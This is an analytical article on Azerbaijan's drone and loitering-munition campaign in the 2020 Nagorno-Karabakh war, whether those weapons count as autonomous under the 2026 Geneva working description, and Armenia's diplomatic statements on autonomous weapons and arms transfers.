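# Drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh War and Armenia's Position on Autonomous Weapons

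## Azerbaijan's drone campaign in the 2020 war

The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War began on 27 September 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had won by the time a Russian-brokered truce ended the war 44 days later, on 10 November. Its Turkish and Israeli armed drones destroyed large numbers of Armenian guns, vehicles and air defence launchers, and its defence ministry published footage of the strikes during the war. Some analysts now see the war as an early case of partly autonomous warfare. Armenia now tells international bodies that it suffered an unprecedented use of autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

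### Background to the conflict

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but most of its people were Armenian. Armenians and Azerbaijanis went to war over it as the Soviet Union collapsed. When the fighting stopped in 1994, Armenian forces held the region and all or part of seven surrounding districts. More than a million people, both Armenians and Azerbaijanis, had lost their homes, according to Crisis Group. The Karabakh Armenians proclaimed a republic, which no member of the United Nations recognised, not even Armenia, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The republic's own army fought alongside Armenia's in 2020, and analysts usually treat the two armies as one.

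Azerbaijan was already using Israeli loitering munitions in April 2016, when four days of fighting killed hundreds. These flying weapons circle over an area until a target is found, then destroy themselves by diving into it. Another short clash followed in July 2020.

Azerbaijan took the rest of Karabakh in a rapid offensive in September 2023, and the entire Armenian population fled. The two governments initialled a peace treaty at the White House in August 2025 but had not signed it by mid-October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Armenia PM hopes for Azerbaijan peace treaty within 5 years*. However, APA (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, quoted Donald Trump at the start of December as saying "There is now peace".

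### The weapons

The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish remotely piloted drone, made the war famous. Its crew on the ground chooses the target and releases the weapon. It can stay up for about a day and carries up to four small laser-guided bombs, which can hit a vehicle eight or nine kilometres away. Sources disagree on how Azerbaijan got its TB2s, and nobody has published a reliable count of them. *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), by Shaan Shaikh and Wes Rumbaugh of the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports of a sale as late as June 2020. *RETEX*, the historian Pierre Grasser's account of the air war from open sources, says an unspecified number arrived from Turkey in July for a joint exercise and never left. Davies (2020), in *Unmanned Aerial Systems in Nagorno-Karabakh*, found no completed sale and thought Turkish crews might be flying them.

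Azerbaijan had owned Israeli loitering munitions for years. The largest, the Harop, can home in on radar emissions, and an operator can also aim it manually. The table lists the main types, with ranges and warheads from Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who run the open-source research blog Oryx, and stock numbers from Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. These figures are estimates, and other authors give different ones. Davies gives the Harop a 15 kg warhead, and Grasser counts fifteen Hermes 900s where Calcara and colleagues count two.

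| Weapon | Role | Range | Warhead | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Armed, remotely piloted | not given | Up to four guided bombs | Unknown |
| Harop | Loitering munition | 1,000 km | 23 kg | 50 |
| SkyStriker | Loitering munition | 100 km | 5 or 10 kg | 100 |
| Orbiter 1K | Loitering munition | 100 km | 3 kg | 80 |
| Hermes 900 and 450, Heron, Aerostar, Searcher | Surveillance | not given | None | 36 in all |
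| An-2 | Decoy | not given | Unguided bombs on some | About 60 |

Azerbaijan also fitted remote controls to dozens of An-2s, Soviet biplanes best known as crop dusters. In late August 2020, it had about sixty An-2s at Yevlakh airport. Armenia had nothing comparable to Azerbaijan's drones. EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, lists light reconnaissance drones and one Armenian-built loitering munition, the HRESH.

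### Opening the sky

Azerbaijan's drones first attacked Armenian air defences. Azerbaijan knew some of their positions before the war, such as those of the short-range Osa missile launchers near the border. To find others, it flew An-2 aircraft over the Armenian lines. Armenian crews that saw an aircraft on their screens would turn their radar on it or fire at it, revealing their own positions, which Azerbaijan then struck. This tactic deceived Armenian crews twice, eight days apart. Calcara and colleagues describe loitering munitions and anti-radiation missiles attacking the radars that had switched on. Grasser is less sure that Azerbaijan tracked the radar emissions, since he knows of no Azerbaijani equipment for doing so. He suggests that Israeli counter-battery radars, which trace shells back to the gun, instead traced the missiles back to their launchers.

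Azerbaijan's ground offensive went badly at first. It launched three assaults on 27 September. The northern one was a feint, and it worked better than planned. Loitering munitions hit Armenian reinforcements travelling in unprotected trucks, and the Armenians, overestimating the attack, withdrew from the area. In the east, on the shortest road to the regional capital, Stepanakert, a column of fourteen infantry fighting vehicles and three tanks advanced without air support. The defenders held, and by 3 October they had burned five of the infantry fighting vehicles and two of the tanks. In the south, where Azerbaijan meant to break through, mines and anti-tank missiles stopped a column near Horadiz while the TB2 crews covering it were destroying three air defence vehicles eight kilometres further north. The Armenian line along the Iranian border gave way only on 3 and 4 October. By then, TB2s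 had destroyed at least six guns and five rocket launchers behind it.

Larger missile batteries still covered the centre of the region, and Grasser finds no sign of TB2s there in the first ten days or so. Between 6 and 9 October, Harops knocked out a medium-range Kub battery and the long-range S-300 site near Stepanakert. In the following week or so, they hit two more S-300 batteries inside Armenia. Azerbaijan sent a TB2 against a third, in the Armenian province of Syunik, probably without bombs to make it less visible on radar. Its crew guided long-range rockets onto the site and filmed the result. By 19 October, every fixed missile site covering Karabakh was out of action.

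### From the guns to Shusha

Facing little air defence, the drones mostly struck targets behind the front. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, examined images of Armenian equipment that drones had demonstrably destroyed. Artillery made up 38% of it, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%, although videos of exploding tanks gave a different impression. Azerbaijani special forces slipped through the lines and marked depots and communication centres with lasers for precision strikes. In the north, Azerbaijan took Gamish Mountain, which overlooks the road between the Armenian front and rear, and drones could then hit traffic on that road.

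The Armenians gathered forces in the east to cut the supply line of the Azerbaijani troops in the south, but their counterattack failed. Azerbaijan took Fizuli, a fortified town on the way north, on 17 October. The Armenians still held Shusha, and its loss later ended the war.

Drones played little part in the assault on Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forest and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the town unseen. Fog had settled by the time they attacked, so drones could not strike the tanks and fighting vehicles of the roughly 2,000 defenders. According to Calcara and colleagues, the attackers fought through the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and portable anti-tank missiles, supported by artillery. Azerbaijan held the town by 9 November, and Armenia agreed to the truce that evening.

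### Two strikes in detail

Armenia's most dangerous weapon against drones was the Tor-M2, a Russian short-range missile launcher with its own radar, which Russia had delivered in December 2019. Armenia had four of them by Grasser's count and six by Hecht's. Around 9 November, a TB2 found one west of Stepanakert. The drone's crew watched from a distance, because the Tor could have shot down anything that came close while its radar was running. After a long wait, the Armenian crew folded the antenna and drove into a building, perhaps for maintenance or rest, which left the launcher unable to detect or fire. Several loitering munitions, which are cheaper than a TB2, then dived on the launcher and destroyed it without the TB2 needing to fire.

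On 26 October, a TB2 crew was following a line of Armenian military trucks when a car of the type officials used overtook the convoy at speed. On a hunch, the operator switched to the car and hit it. Two people climbed out of the burning wreck, including Jalal Harutyunyan, Karabakh's defence minister. The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *The Military Dimension of the Conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) lists the strike among the war's "targeted killings", but Grasser concludes from the video that it was unplanned and that Harutyunyan got out of the car.

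### Why the air defences failed

Armenia had many missile launchers, but hardly any were suited to shooting down drones. The short-range Strela-10 and Osa could not reach a TB2, which flew too high and could release its bombs from beyond their range. The bigger Kub, Krug and S-300 had the reach, but their designers had tuned the radars to ignore small, slow objects so that birds would not clutter the screen, and this filtered out drones too. The systems also did not share what they detected. Calcara and colleagues point out that a short-range unit sometimes picked up a drone it could not hit and had no way to hand the target to a launcher that could.

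Analysts disagree about whether jamming helped. Shaikh and Rumbaugh at CSIS report that a Russian jammer, the Polye-21, disrupted Azerbaijani drones, but for only four days. Mitzer and Oliemans dismiss Russian electronic warfare in this war entirely. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, suspects that the jamming that mattered was Azerbaijan's, which blinded Armenian radars so that Azerbaijani drones could destroy the batteries. Rubin, who once ran Israel's missile defence programme, admits that nobody quite knew how it had happened. Other analysts name a Turkish system, KORAL, but they rely on unconfirmed reports.

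Armenia also made mistakes. According to PISM, it had intelligence that Azerbaijan was mobilising and ignored it. It had built only one line of fortifications, mostly in the north, where the mountains already provided some protection. It may also have been overconfident after the July 2020 clash, when an Armenian general boasted that his men had shot down more than a dozen Israeli strike drones in days. Hecht thinks that success may have been real, because a loitering munition has to fly right up to its target, within range of ordinary guns. The TB2, the only weapon Azerbaijan added between that clash and the war, does not have to get that close.

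Many analysts also blame Armenian troops for bunching up in the open. Hecht disagrees because most of the terrain has no tall vegetation, some videos show drones hitting vehicles under nets or in small woods, and an army in hiding can neither bring up reserves nor counterattack. This answers the criticism of units on the move, but it is a weaker defense of the S-300 batteries, which Grasser found without camouflage or protective walls well into October.

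### Counting the losses

Most figures for destroyed equipment come from a list by Oryx (2020), which counts a vehicle only if a photograph or video shows it destroyed or captured. Its totals are therefore minimums. On 2 November 2020 the list showed 177 Armenian and 26 Azerbaijani tanks lost. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reproduces these numbers but advises treating them with considerable caution. CACI Analyst (2021) puts the final Armenian loss at over 190 tanks.

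Two later tallies cover drones alone. Mitzer and Oliemans credit TB2s with 567 ground targets and loitering munitions with 74, for a total of 641. Hecht, using the Oryx list as it stood in October 2021, counts 563. Hecht excluded about 85 jeeps, vans and similar vehicles to compare the list with the losses claimed by Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, and adding them back mostly closes the gap. Hecht's 563 is about three quarters of the destroyed equipment in the images and nearly 45% of Aliyev's total claim, or about 13 targets a day. If drones accounted for three quarters of Aliyev's whole list, the rate would be 22 a day, which is substantial over six weeks but not overwhelming.

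Drones are bound to be overrepresented in these numbers because they film their own strikes, while howitzers do not. Azerbaijan also chose which footage to release and showed no misses. The split between TB2s and loitering munitions is uncertain because TB2s often filmed the loitering munitions' strikes. Official claims are even less reliable. Azerbaijan's running total of destroyed air defence systems reached 61 on 7 October and dropped to 27 two days later, and Armenia offered no evidence for its claim to have shot down 264 drones. Calcara and colleagues could confirm the loss of two TB2s.

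Azerbaijan first reported 2,783 soldiers killed and Armenia at least 2,718, according to the Associated Press (2020). By early 2022, Hecht's figures were at least 2,900 for Azerbaijan and almost 4,000 dead and missing for the Armenian side. *The casualties of war*, a demographic study, does not use official tolls but compares deaths in 2020 with the trend of the previous five years. It finds almost 6,500 excess deaths among people aged 15 to 49: about 3,400 in Azerbaijan, 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in Karabakh. By most accounts other than Azerbaijan's own, Turkey also brought fighters from Syria to fight for Azerbaijan. Perhaps 250 to 540 of them died, and neither method covers them. The field investigation by IPHR/Truth Hounds (2021) gives official estimates of 100 Azerbaijani and 55 Armenian civilians killed.

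### Did drones win the war?

John Antal, writing in European Security & Defence (2021), called the 2020 war "the first modern war primarily decided by unmanned weapons". He writes that drones, and artillery firing at targets they had spotted, decided most engagements before the infantry met. He credits unmanned systems with destroying as many as 185 tanks, 90 other armoured vehicles, 182 guns, 73 rocket launchers, 45 air defence systems and 450 other vehicles.

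Those figures add up to 1,025 targets, while Mitzer and Oliemans could confirm 641. The tank figure is the clearest problem. Going by Hecht's percentages, drones certainly destroyed roughly 125 tanks and other armoured vehicles combined, whereas 185 is close to the number of tanks that Armenian forces lost to all causes, including capture. Antal seems to have attributed nearly all of these losses to drones. He does concede that the weather stayed good until the last week and that the Armenian air defences were ineffective.

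Several analysts doubt that drones revolutionised war. Kofman (2020) argues that their effect was not new, because air power has always devastated large ground forces that lack decent air defences. Shaikh and Rumbaugh stress the combination of drones with artillery. Calcara and colleagues reason that revolutionary drones would get through air defences unaided, whereas Azerbaijan's needed decoys, jamming and a weak opponent. Such drones should also help the weaker side, but Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 against Armenia's $638 million, and had Turkish advisers, equipment and troops. Nor did drones make close combat unnecessary, since infantry took Shusha. Hecht adds that too many Azerbaijani soldiers died for the army to have simply advanced behind its drones. He also argues that a good conventional air force would have done at least as well, which is probably true, but Azerbaijan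 did not have one and could not have afforded one.

Two episodes from the ground war come close to testing how much Azerbaijan's victory depended on drones, and they point in different directions. The column that attacked in the east without air cover failed against defenders who were no worse armed, which suggests how the whole war might have gone without drones. Shusha fell in fog, with no drones overhead. But by then the Armenians had been losing guns, trucks and roads to air attack for six weeks, so Shusha's fall shows only that drones could not complete the victory by themselves. It is little evidence of whether Azerbaijan could have reached that point without them. Both episodes fit Hecht's conclusion that drones were essential but did not win the war alone. The count of drone kills also misses part of their effect, because it excludes targets hit by artillery using a drone's coordinates.

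Other wars make it easier to judge how much the result depended on weak air defences. In Libya, the Tripoli government flew TB2s against an enemy with modern Russian Pantsir launchers and lost twenty-two of its twenty-four drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Its drone operations stopped, and resumed only after Turkey brought in its own missile batteries and jammers. The TB2 had a mixed record in Ukraine, though some observers again called it decisive in 2022. Calcara's group, writing on Lawfare, attributed that record to the same contest between drones and air defences.

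## How autonomous the weapons were

Whether Azerbaijan used autonomous weapons in 2020 depends on how the term is defined. States have no binding definition, but they have had an agreed working description since September 2026. It comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

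### The test

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, keeps the three tasks but changes some of the other wording. In the new version, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the components need only be "operating together", the system must be "capable of" the three tasks "in a way that results in loss of life", and the person who does not intervene is "a human being operating the system".

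Aurel Sari, the Exeter law professor who wrote that post, thinks the change from "functionally integrated" widened the description. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the old wording excluded the weather station. The new wording could include a loose network of sensors, software and launchers whose parts change from one strike to the next. The group's chair said the meaning was the same. The scope of the description matters for Karabakh because Azerbaijan often found a target with one aircraft and hit it with another weapon.

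Shortly before the adoption, the chair also put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of its main function or the purpose it was designed for. The chair added that a weapon is still autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The paragraph makes an exception where the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation.

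### Who did what

The table divides an attack into six functions and shows who performs each, with separate columns for the Harop's two guidance modes. The radar column is based on Sari's description of the Harpy, an older loitering munition also made by the Israeli company IAI, on the assumption that the Harop's radar mode works the same way.

| Function | TB2 | Harop, operator steering by camera | Harop, homing on radar |
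|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Autopilot, under the crew's direction | Autopilot and operator | Weapon |
| Search | Crew | Operator | Weapon, in an area people chose |
| Identification | Crew | Operator | Weapon, using stored radar signatures |
| Selection | Crew | Operator | Weapon |
| Decision to strike | Crew | Operator, who can abort | No separate human decision after launch |
| Final guidance | Bomb follows a laser spot on the target | Weapon and operator | Weapon |

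The TB2 does not meet the test for an autonomous weapon. Its autopilot does much of the flying, but flying is not one of the three functions in the test. Turkey, where the TB2 is made, told the Geneva meeting that it read a related paragraph as allowing autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person had authorised. The bomb steers itself for the last few seconds towards a laser spot that somebody holds on the target. By then the crew has already found, recognised and chosen the vehicle.

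A Harop steered by an operator also mostly falls outside the description, because a person sees the target on a screen and picks it. The operator can call off the dive, but that alone does not exclude the weapon. The December draft lists timely deactivation among the safeguards that states should provide for autonomous weapons, so a weapon that can be deactivated can still be autonomous.

A Harop attack steered by an operator mostly falls outside the description, but not entirely, because the description depends on what the weapon can do. The Harop can also home in on radar, so on a strict reading it would count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator steers it all the way down. The exception for specific targets, by contrast, depends on what people did in a particular attack. The chair wanted the description and the exception read together, which probably excludes the operator's attack,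 but the text is poorly suited to a weapon with two modes.

### Why radar homing is the hard case

According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a Harpy's crew can send it to an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles there, searching for emissions, and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air defence systems. It dives if a signal matches, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

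People have still judged that hostile radars in general are lawful targets, put together the library, set how close a match has to be and chosen the area, but the crew doesn't know which radar will be hit, or whether any will. On the chair's reading, choosing a class of targets is not enough to take a weapon out of the description, so a Harop used this way fits it. A defender of the weapon could respond that these decisions amount to choosing the target, and that the Harpy just finds it. It makes little difference that the seeker follows a machine rather than a person, because radar crews often sit in or beside the equipment, and the December draft had already provided that a system is not excluded just because it can be used only to destroy objects.

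Sari draws the line at the specific target because international humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they are about to hit is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that this object is the one the attacker means to hit. An operator who has chosen a specific vehicle can do all of this before firing, but someone launching a Harpy can do only the legal classification, and only for radars as a class, because there is no particular object to check yet.

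The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make every legal judgement, which for a weapon like this means before activation. The user would have to be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it flies. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. He concludes that the law lets a machine do part of the verification, provided the operator can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards. This dispute is easier to resolve when the target is a radar, because a signal that matches a military air defence radar is fairly good evidence of a military target. But the signal does not show who is nearby, and attackers must also weigh the likely harm to civilians.

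An attack is harder to classify when the crew already knows roughly what it wants to hit. Suppose an Azerbaijani crew chose a particular S-300 battery, and the Harop then homed on whichever of the battery's radars was transmitting. The report's phrase is "specific group of targets", and the chair's example of a formation suggests that this attack would fall outside the description. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records in its transcript of the debate on 31 August that Bangladesh had argued for "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose each object. With that wording, the attack would probably have counted as autonomous.

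Ireland warned in that debate that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon flies, and that the exception would exempt such weapons. It supported a Brazilian proposal to take the time and circumstances of the attack into account. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation replied that what matters is who determines the target, not exactly when the strike follows. Ireland's concern applies to a Harop flying hundreds of kilometres to a mobile launcher, because the launcher may have driven off and a different radar may be transmitting near the same spot. The concern is weaker for a fixed S-300 site.

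### Which mode Azerbaijan used

The evidence does not settle how crews used the Harop in 2020. A product description can show that the weapon is able to home on radar, but not that its crew used that mode. Video often doesn't help either. If a TB2 filmed a loitering munition diving into a launcher, the footage would look much the same whether an operator had picked the launcher or the munition had followed the launcher's signal.

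The best evidence for radar homing is Calcara and colleagues' account of loitering munitions attacking radars that the An-2 decoys had exposed. If Harops were already circling and dived on whatever began to transmit, they selected their targets autonomously in the Geneva text's sense. But people could also have chosen each target, by noting where the signal came from and sending an operator to look for the launcher by camera.

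Grasser's doubts matter more for the question of autonomy than for the history of the campaign. If counter-battery radars located the launchers, as he suggests, Azerbaijani officers would have known each launcher's position before sending a weapon and could have chosen each target individually. Either explanation accounts for the destroyed launchers, but the two imply opposite answers about autonomy.

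The Harop strikes on the Kub battery and the S-300 sites in October are just as uncertain. They are the obvious candidates for radar homing, because the targets had powerful radars and the Harop has a seeker for them. But the targets were also at fixed sites, some without camouflage, so Azerbaijan could have picked them out in advance.

In one attack on an air defence system, the loitering munitions almost certainly did not home in on radar. The crew of the Tor-M2 west of Stepanakert had already folded its antenna when the munitions dived, so there was no signal to follow, and a TB2 crew had found the launcher. Even if Sari is right that the new wording can treat several linked weapons as one system, people identified and selected the target in this case.

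The loss figures also limit how much of the campaign could have been autonomous in this way. By Mitzer and Oliemans' count, loitering munitions made only about one in nine of the confirmed drone kills. Radar homing also works only on targets that transmit, and by Hecht's percentages only about one target in eight was something other than a gun, truck or armoured vehicle. These counts are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for radar homing to have been the usual way drones destroyed their targets.

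A small share of the kills could still have been important. The missile batteries kept TB2s out of the centre of the region. If Harops found even a few of these batteries without an operator choosing the target, an autonomous weapon helped open that airspace to the remotely piloted TB2s. The evidence described here is consistent with this but does not demonstrate it.

### How analysts read the war

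Analysts who call the war an early case of partly autonomous warfare usually mean its use of loitering munitions. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (2021) discusses Karabakh and argues that these weapons are a test-bed for fighting independent of human control. It notes that the first models attacked one kind of air defence installation autonomously, and that better sensors, processors and communications have since let loitering munitions take over work from crewed aircraft and artillery. "Semi-autonomous" here means that the weapon performs some functions itself, and the number of those functions is growing.

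The Harop doesn't fit this story of steady growth very well. Its predecessor, the Harpy, could already home on radar. IAI added a camera and a link to an operator so that the Harop could also attack things that do not transmit, which made it less autonomous than the Harpy in most of its uses. An article in E-International Relations lists "the Israeli Harop/Harpy" among examples of AI-driven autonomy already in use, without distinguishing between the two. Matching a radar signal against a library also does not need anything that most people would now call AI.

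"Semi-autonomous" also has an official American meaning. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy, which CNAS (2023) published with commentary, treats autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as separate classes. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may track the target and guide the weapon to it. A Harop steered by an operator belongs in this class, as do many ordinary guided missiles. The 2020 war was semi-autonomous in this sense, but so were wars fought decades earlier.

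Other analysts explain the result without autonomy. Kofman and Hecht argue that the drones served as an ordinary air force. On this view, Azerbaijan's weapons were precise, their crews were out of danger, and "semi-autonomous" means at most an autopilot and a guided bomb. Even Antal, who makes the largest claims for the drones, calls them "unmanned", which describes where the crew sits and not who chooses the target. This explanation fits the TB2, which accounts for most of the confirmed kills. It is weakest for the attacks on air defences, where it requires assuming that operators chose the radars.

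Writing on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control over the use of force, and they count Nagorno-Karabakh among the wars in which armies have used them. Their longer study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), examines how such weapons have affected practices and norms of human control since the 1980s. The accompanying *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) describes the automated and autonomous functions of 24 types. Bode and Watts want legally binding rules. In their view, the label "semi-autonomous" is not reassuring, because it indicates that someone approved the strike but not how much that person saw, understood or could still change.

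This worry is reasonable, but applying it to 2020 would require knowing what Harop operators saw on their screens and how long they had to respond. The better-documented TB2 strikes give mixed evidence. The crew watching the Tor had plenty of time and used it, while the operator who hit the Karabakh defence minister's car switched targets on a hunch. Both strikes were under full human control in the Geneva sense, but the second was a poor example of careful judgement.

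Recent work disagrees on where to draw the line. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* finds that loitering munitions usually operate with human approval but appear able to apply force without it. That is close to the September 2026 emphasis on capability and would cover the Harop whichever mode Azerbaijan used. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) goes further and illustrates the problem with LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that US forces used against Iran in February 2026. It navigates autonomously to a target and explodes on impact. If people chose that target, LUCAS as described flies autonomously but does not select its own target, so it would fail the Geneva test for much the same reason as a Harop aimed by an operator.

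Sari's other example is a bigger problem for the distinction between the Harop's two modes. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli company Rafael, can be trained before a strike to recognize a type of target in its camera images. Unlike the Harpy, which identifies targets by their radar signals, it can identify a gun or truck that transmits nothing. But the identification is less certain, because a vehicle's shape is weaker evidence of what it is than a military radar's signal. If a loitering munition had this kind of software, its camera would no longer imply that an operator was choosing the target.

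## What Armenia has said about autonomous weapons

Armenian politicians were calling drones autonomous weapons three years before the war. In autumn 2017, the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, where members of the European Parliament meet legislators from the European Union's eastern neighbours, adopted seven resolutions at a session in Kyiv. Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, lists one on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Armenia's delegation had drafted.

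### The 2017 resolution and the Orbiter affair

The Euronest Parliamentary Assembly adopted an Armenian resolution that condemned the targeted use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians in conflict zones and called for investigation mechanisms there, according to Armenpress' *Armenia's urgent resolution on "lethal autonomous weapons" adopted at Euronest PA*. Azerbaijan's delegation voted against the resolution, which was not binding on governments. Armen Ashotyan, who led the Armenian delegation, said it was "first of all" about advanced drones, and he cited Israel's recent suspension of a drone maker's export licence as a precedent.

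In July 2017, the Israeli company Aeronautics sent a team to Baku to demonstrate its Orbiter 1K loitering munition. According to a complaint leaked to the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Azerbaijanis asked the team to attack an Armenian position. The two operators refused, despite threats from their superiors. According to Gross's *Israeli dronemaker allowed to renew sales to Azeris, but top officials suspended*, two senior colleagues then tried to carry out the attack themselves, but they lacked the experience and missed. The USC Institute of Armenian Studies (2017) says the operators filed the complaint, alleging that the company had punished them for refusing.

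The Jerusalem Post reported that the drone exploded several dozen metres from the position and mentioned no casualties, but RFE/RL (2018) cited an Armenian colonel who confirmed that two soldiers were lightly wounded. Aeronautics told FlightGlobal that it never demonstrates its systems against live targets and had kept to that rule. It added that only customers use its weapons operationally, so its denial does not rule out an Azerbaijani attack.

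Israel's defence ministry suspended the licence to sell the Orbiter 1K to Azerbaijan in August 2017, about a week and a half after the story broke. It restored the licence in early 2019, while prosecutors were still considering charges, and instead barred three company officials from exporting. Azerbaijan had Orbiter 1Ks in its arsenal when it fought the 2020 war. In December 2021 prosecutors charged Aeronautics and three senior employees with breaking the defence export law, according to Armenpress' *Charges pressed against Israeli company and its senior employees which used drones*. A court order prevents the press from publishing more, and no verdict seems to be public.

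If the complaint is accurate, this was a poor example of an autonomous weapon, because the attack needed human operators. The first operators were able to refuse, and their replacements missed because they lacked practice. It is a better example of what can happen when a company sells weapons to one side of an unresolved conflict. Controlling such sales later became the most distinctive part of Armenia's position.

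### The statements since 2020

Armenia did not complain about autonomous weapons at the United Nations in the first weeks of the war. In his statement of 12 October 2020 to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Ambassador Mher Margaryan listed drones among the tanks, artillery and aircraft that Azerbaijan had massed, and mentioned them again as part of Turkey's support. He also complained about "banned weaponry", by which he meant cluster bombs. His silence about autonomous weapons is weak evidence of what Armenia believed, since an ambassador two weeks into a war had more urgent things to raise. But Armenian legislators had already used the term about an Israeli loitering munition, so he could have used it too.

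In February 2025, Armenia said at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body in Vienna, that it had suffered from the "unprecedented use of autonomous weapons systems" (Delegation of Armenia to the OSCE, 2025). It counted loitering munitions and drones of every kind as autonomous weapons, and said they had struck civilian infrastructure and cultural heritage sites as well as military installations. It did not name Azerbaijan or give the year, referring only to "our not very distant past".

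The same statement made most of the points Armenia has repeated since. Armenia said in it that international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, including those with AI or autonomous functions, that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that states that make advanced weapons must take care over who gets them. In a statement to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2025, the Armenian delegation also called for some autonomous weapons to be prohibited. That September, Deputy Foreign Minister Robert Abisoghomonyan told the Security Council that the law must apply to all weapons, "past, present, and future". According to Armenpress' *Int'l law must apply to all weapons*, he also said that states could discuss the benefits of military AI only once they had regulations and a common understanding. He distinguished drones from lethal autonomous weapons, which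 the OSCE delegation had not done.

Armenia gave the fullest version of its position on 23 October 2025, when the diplomat Arsen Kotanjyan addressed the First Committee. He said Armenia "fully supports" the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. He also complained that the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had not fully dealt with transfers. Its members mostly discuss how armies should develop and use autonomous weapons. Armenia wants them also to discuss who may sell these weapons and to whom, because it lost the 2020 war to an opponent whose best autonomous weapons were imported.

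Armenia said less in 2026. Foreign Minister Ararat Mirzoyan briefly addressed autonomous weapons in his February statement to the Conference on Disarmament, and Kotanjyan's April statement to the Disarmament Commission dealt only with human judgement and responsibility. In September, Mirzoyan took part in discussions on AI at UN headquarters (ArmInfo, 2026). In the First Committee's October debate on nuclear weapons, the delegation spoke about nuclear treaties and nuclear energy (Tert.am, 2026). Armenia does not appear to have published a new position on autonomous weapons that autumn.

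### Control before the weapon picks its target

Armenia's most technical contribution is a 2025 paper for the Secretary-General's report on military AI. In it, Armenia objects to vague terms such as "effective" or "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. It argues that these terms may imply that people could exercise control before a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target on its own.

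The Harpy illustrates the problem because its crew makes every decision before launch. A government could call this context-appropriate control on the grounds that few civilians live in the area and military radars are easy to recognise, even though nobody would have checked who was near the radar.

Armenia does not reject human control before launch outright, but it argues that states that accept it must decide which circumstances matter. It suggests the surroundings, the type of target, the weapon's abilities and the time available. It also mentions the reliability of the AI and the quality of its data, because a person who cannot tell how a system reached its result may be unable to correct it. The paper separately warns that the growing autonomy of "smart" bombs and mines could make human control less clear.

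Armenia asks states to say what makes human control before launch sufficient. Defenders of the vague wording could reply that such control can be strict. A crew that sends a Harpy to a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes may understand the likely result better than an operator with two seconds to approve a blurred image. This is a good argument against requiring human approval at the last moment in every case, but it does not answer Armenia's request.

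In April 2025 Armenia's delegation said that systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgment should be considered impermissible". The scope of this proposed ban depends on a phrase that Armenia itself considers unclear. The ban would allow the Harpy if control before launch is enough, and would prohibit it otherwise.

### Prohibition and a treaty

The table compares what Armenia has said about prohibiting autonomous weapons and about transfers.

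| Statement | Prohibition | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| OSCE, February 2025 | No call for a ban, but room for new law | None if there is "reasonable concern" about grave violations |
| Disarmament Commission, April 2025 | Ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law; those without context-appropriate control are "impermissible" | Not mentioned |
| Paper on military AI, 2025 | No call for a ban | None if "credible concerns exist" about the recipient's record |
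| First Committee, 23 October 2025 | Ban inherently indiscriminate systems that cannot comply; regulate use of the rest | "Utmost due diligence" for autonomous weapons |
| Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Regulatory measures, including restrictions" | No conventional arms where there is a risk of violations |
| Disarmament Commission, April 2026 | No call for a ban | Not mentioned |

Armenia's wording on prohibition was strongest in April 2025 and had softened by February 2026. Mirzoyan's version covers more weapons, because it applies wherever compliance with the law "cannot be reliably ensured" and not only where compliance is impossible. But a state could satisfy it by restricting a weapon without banning it.

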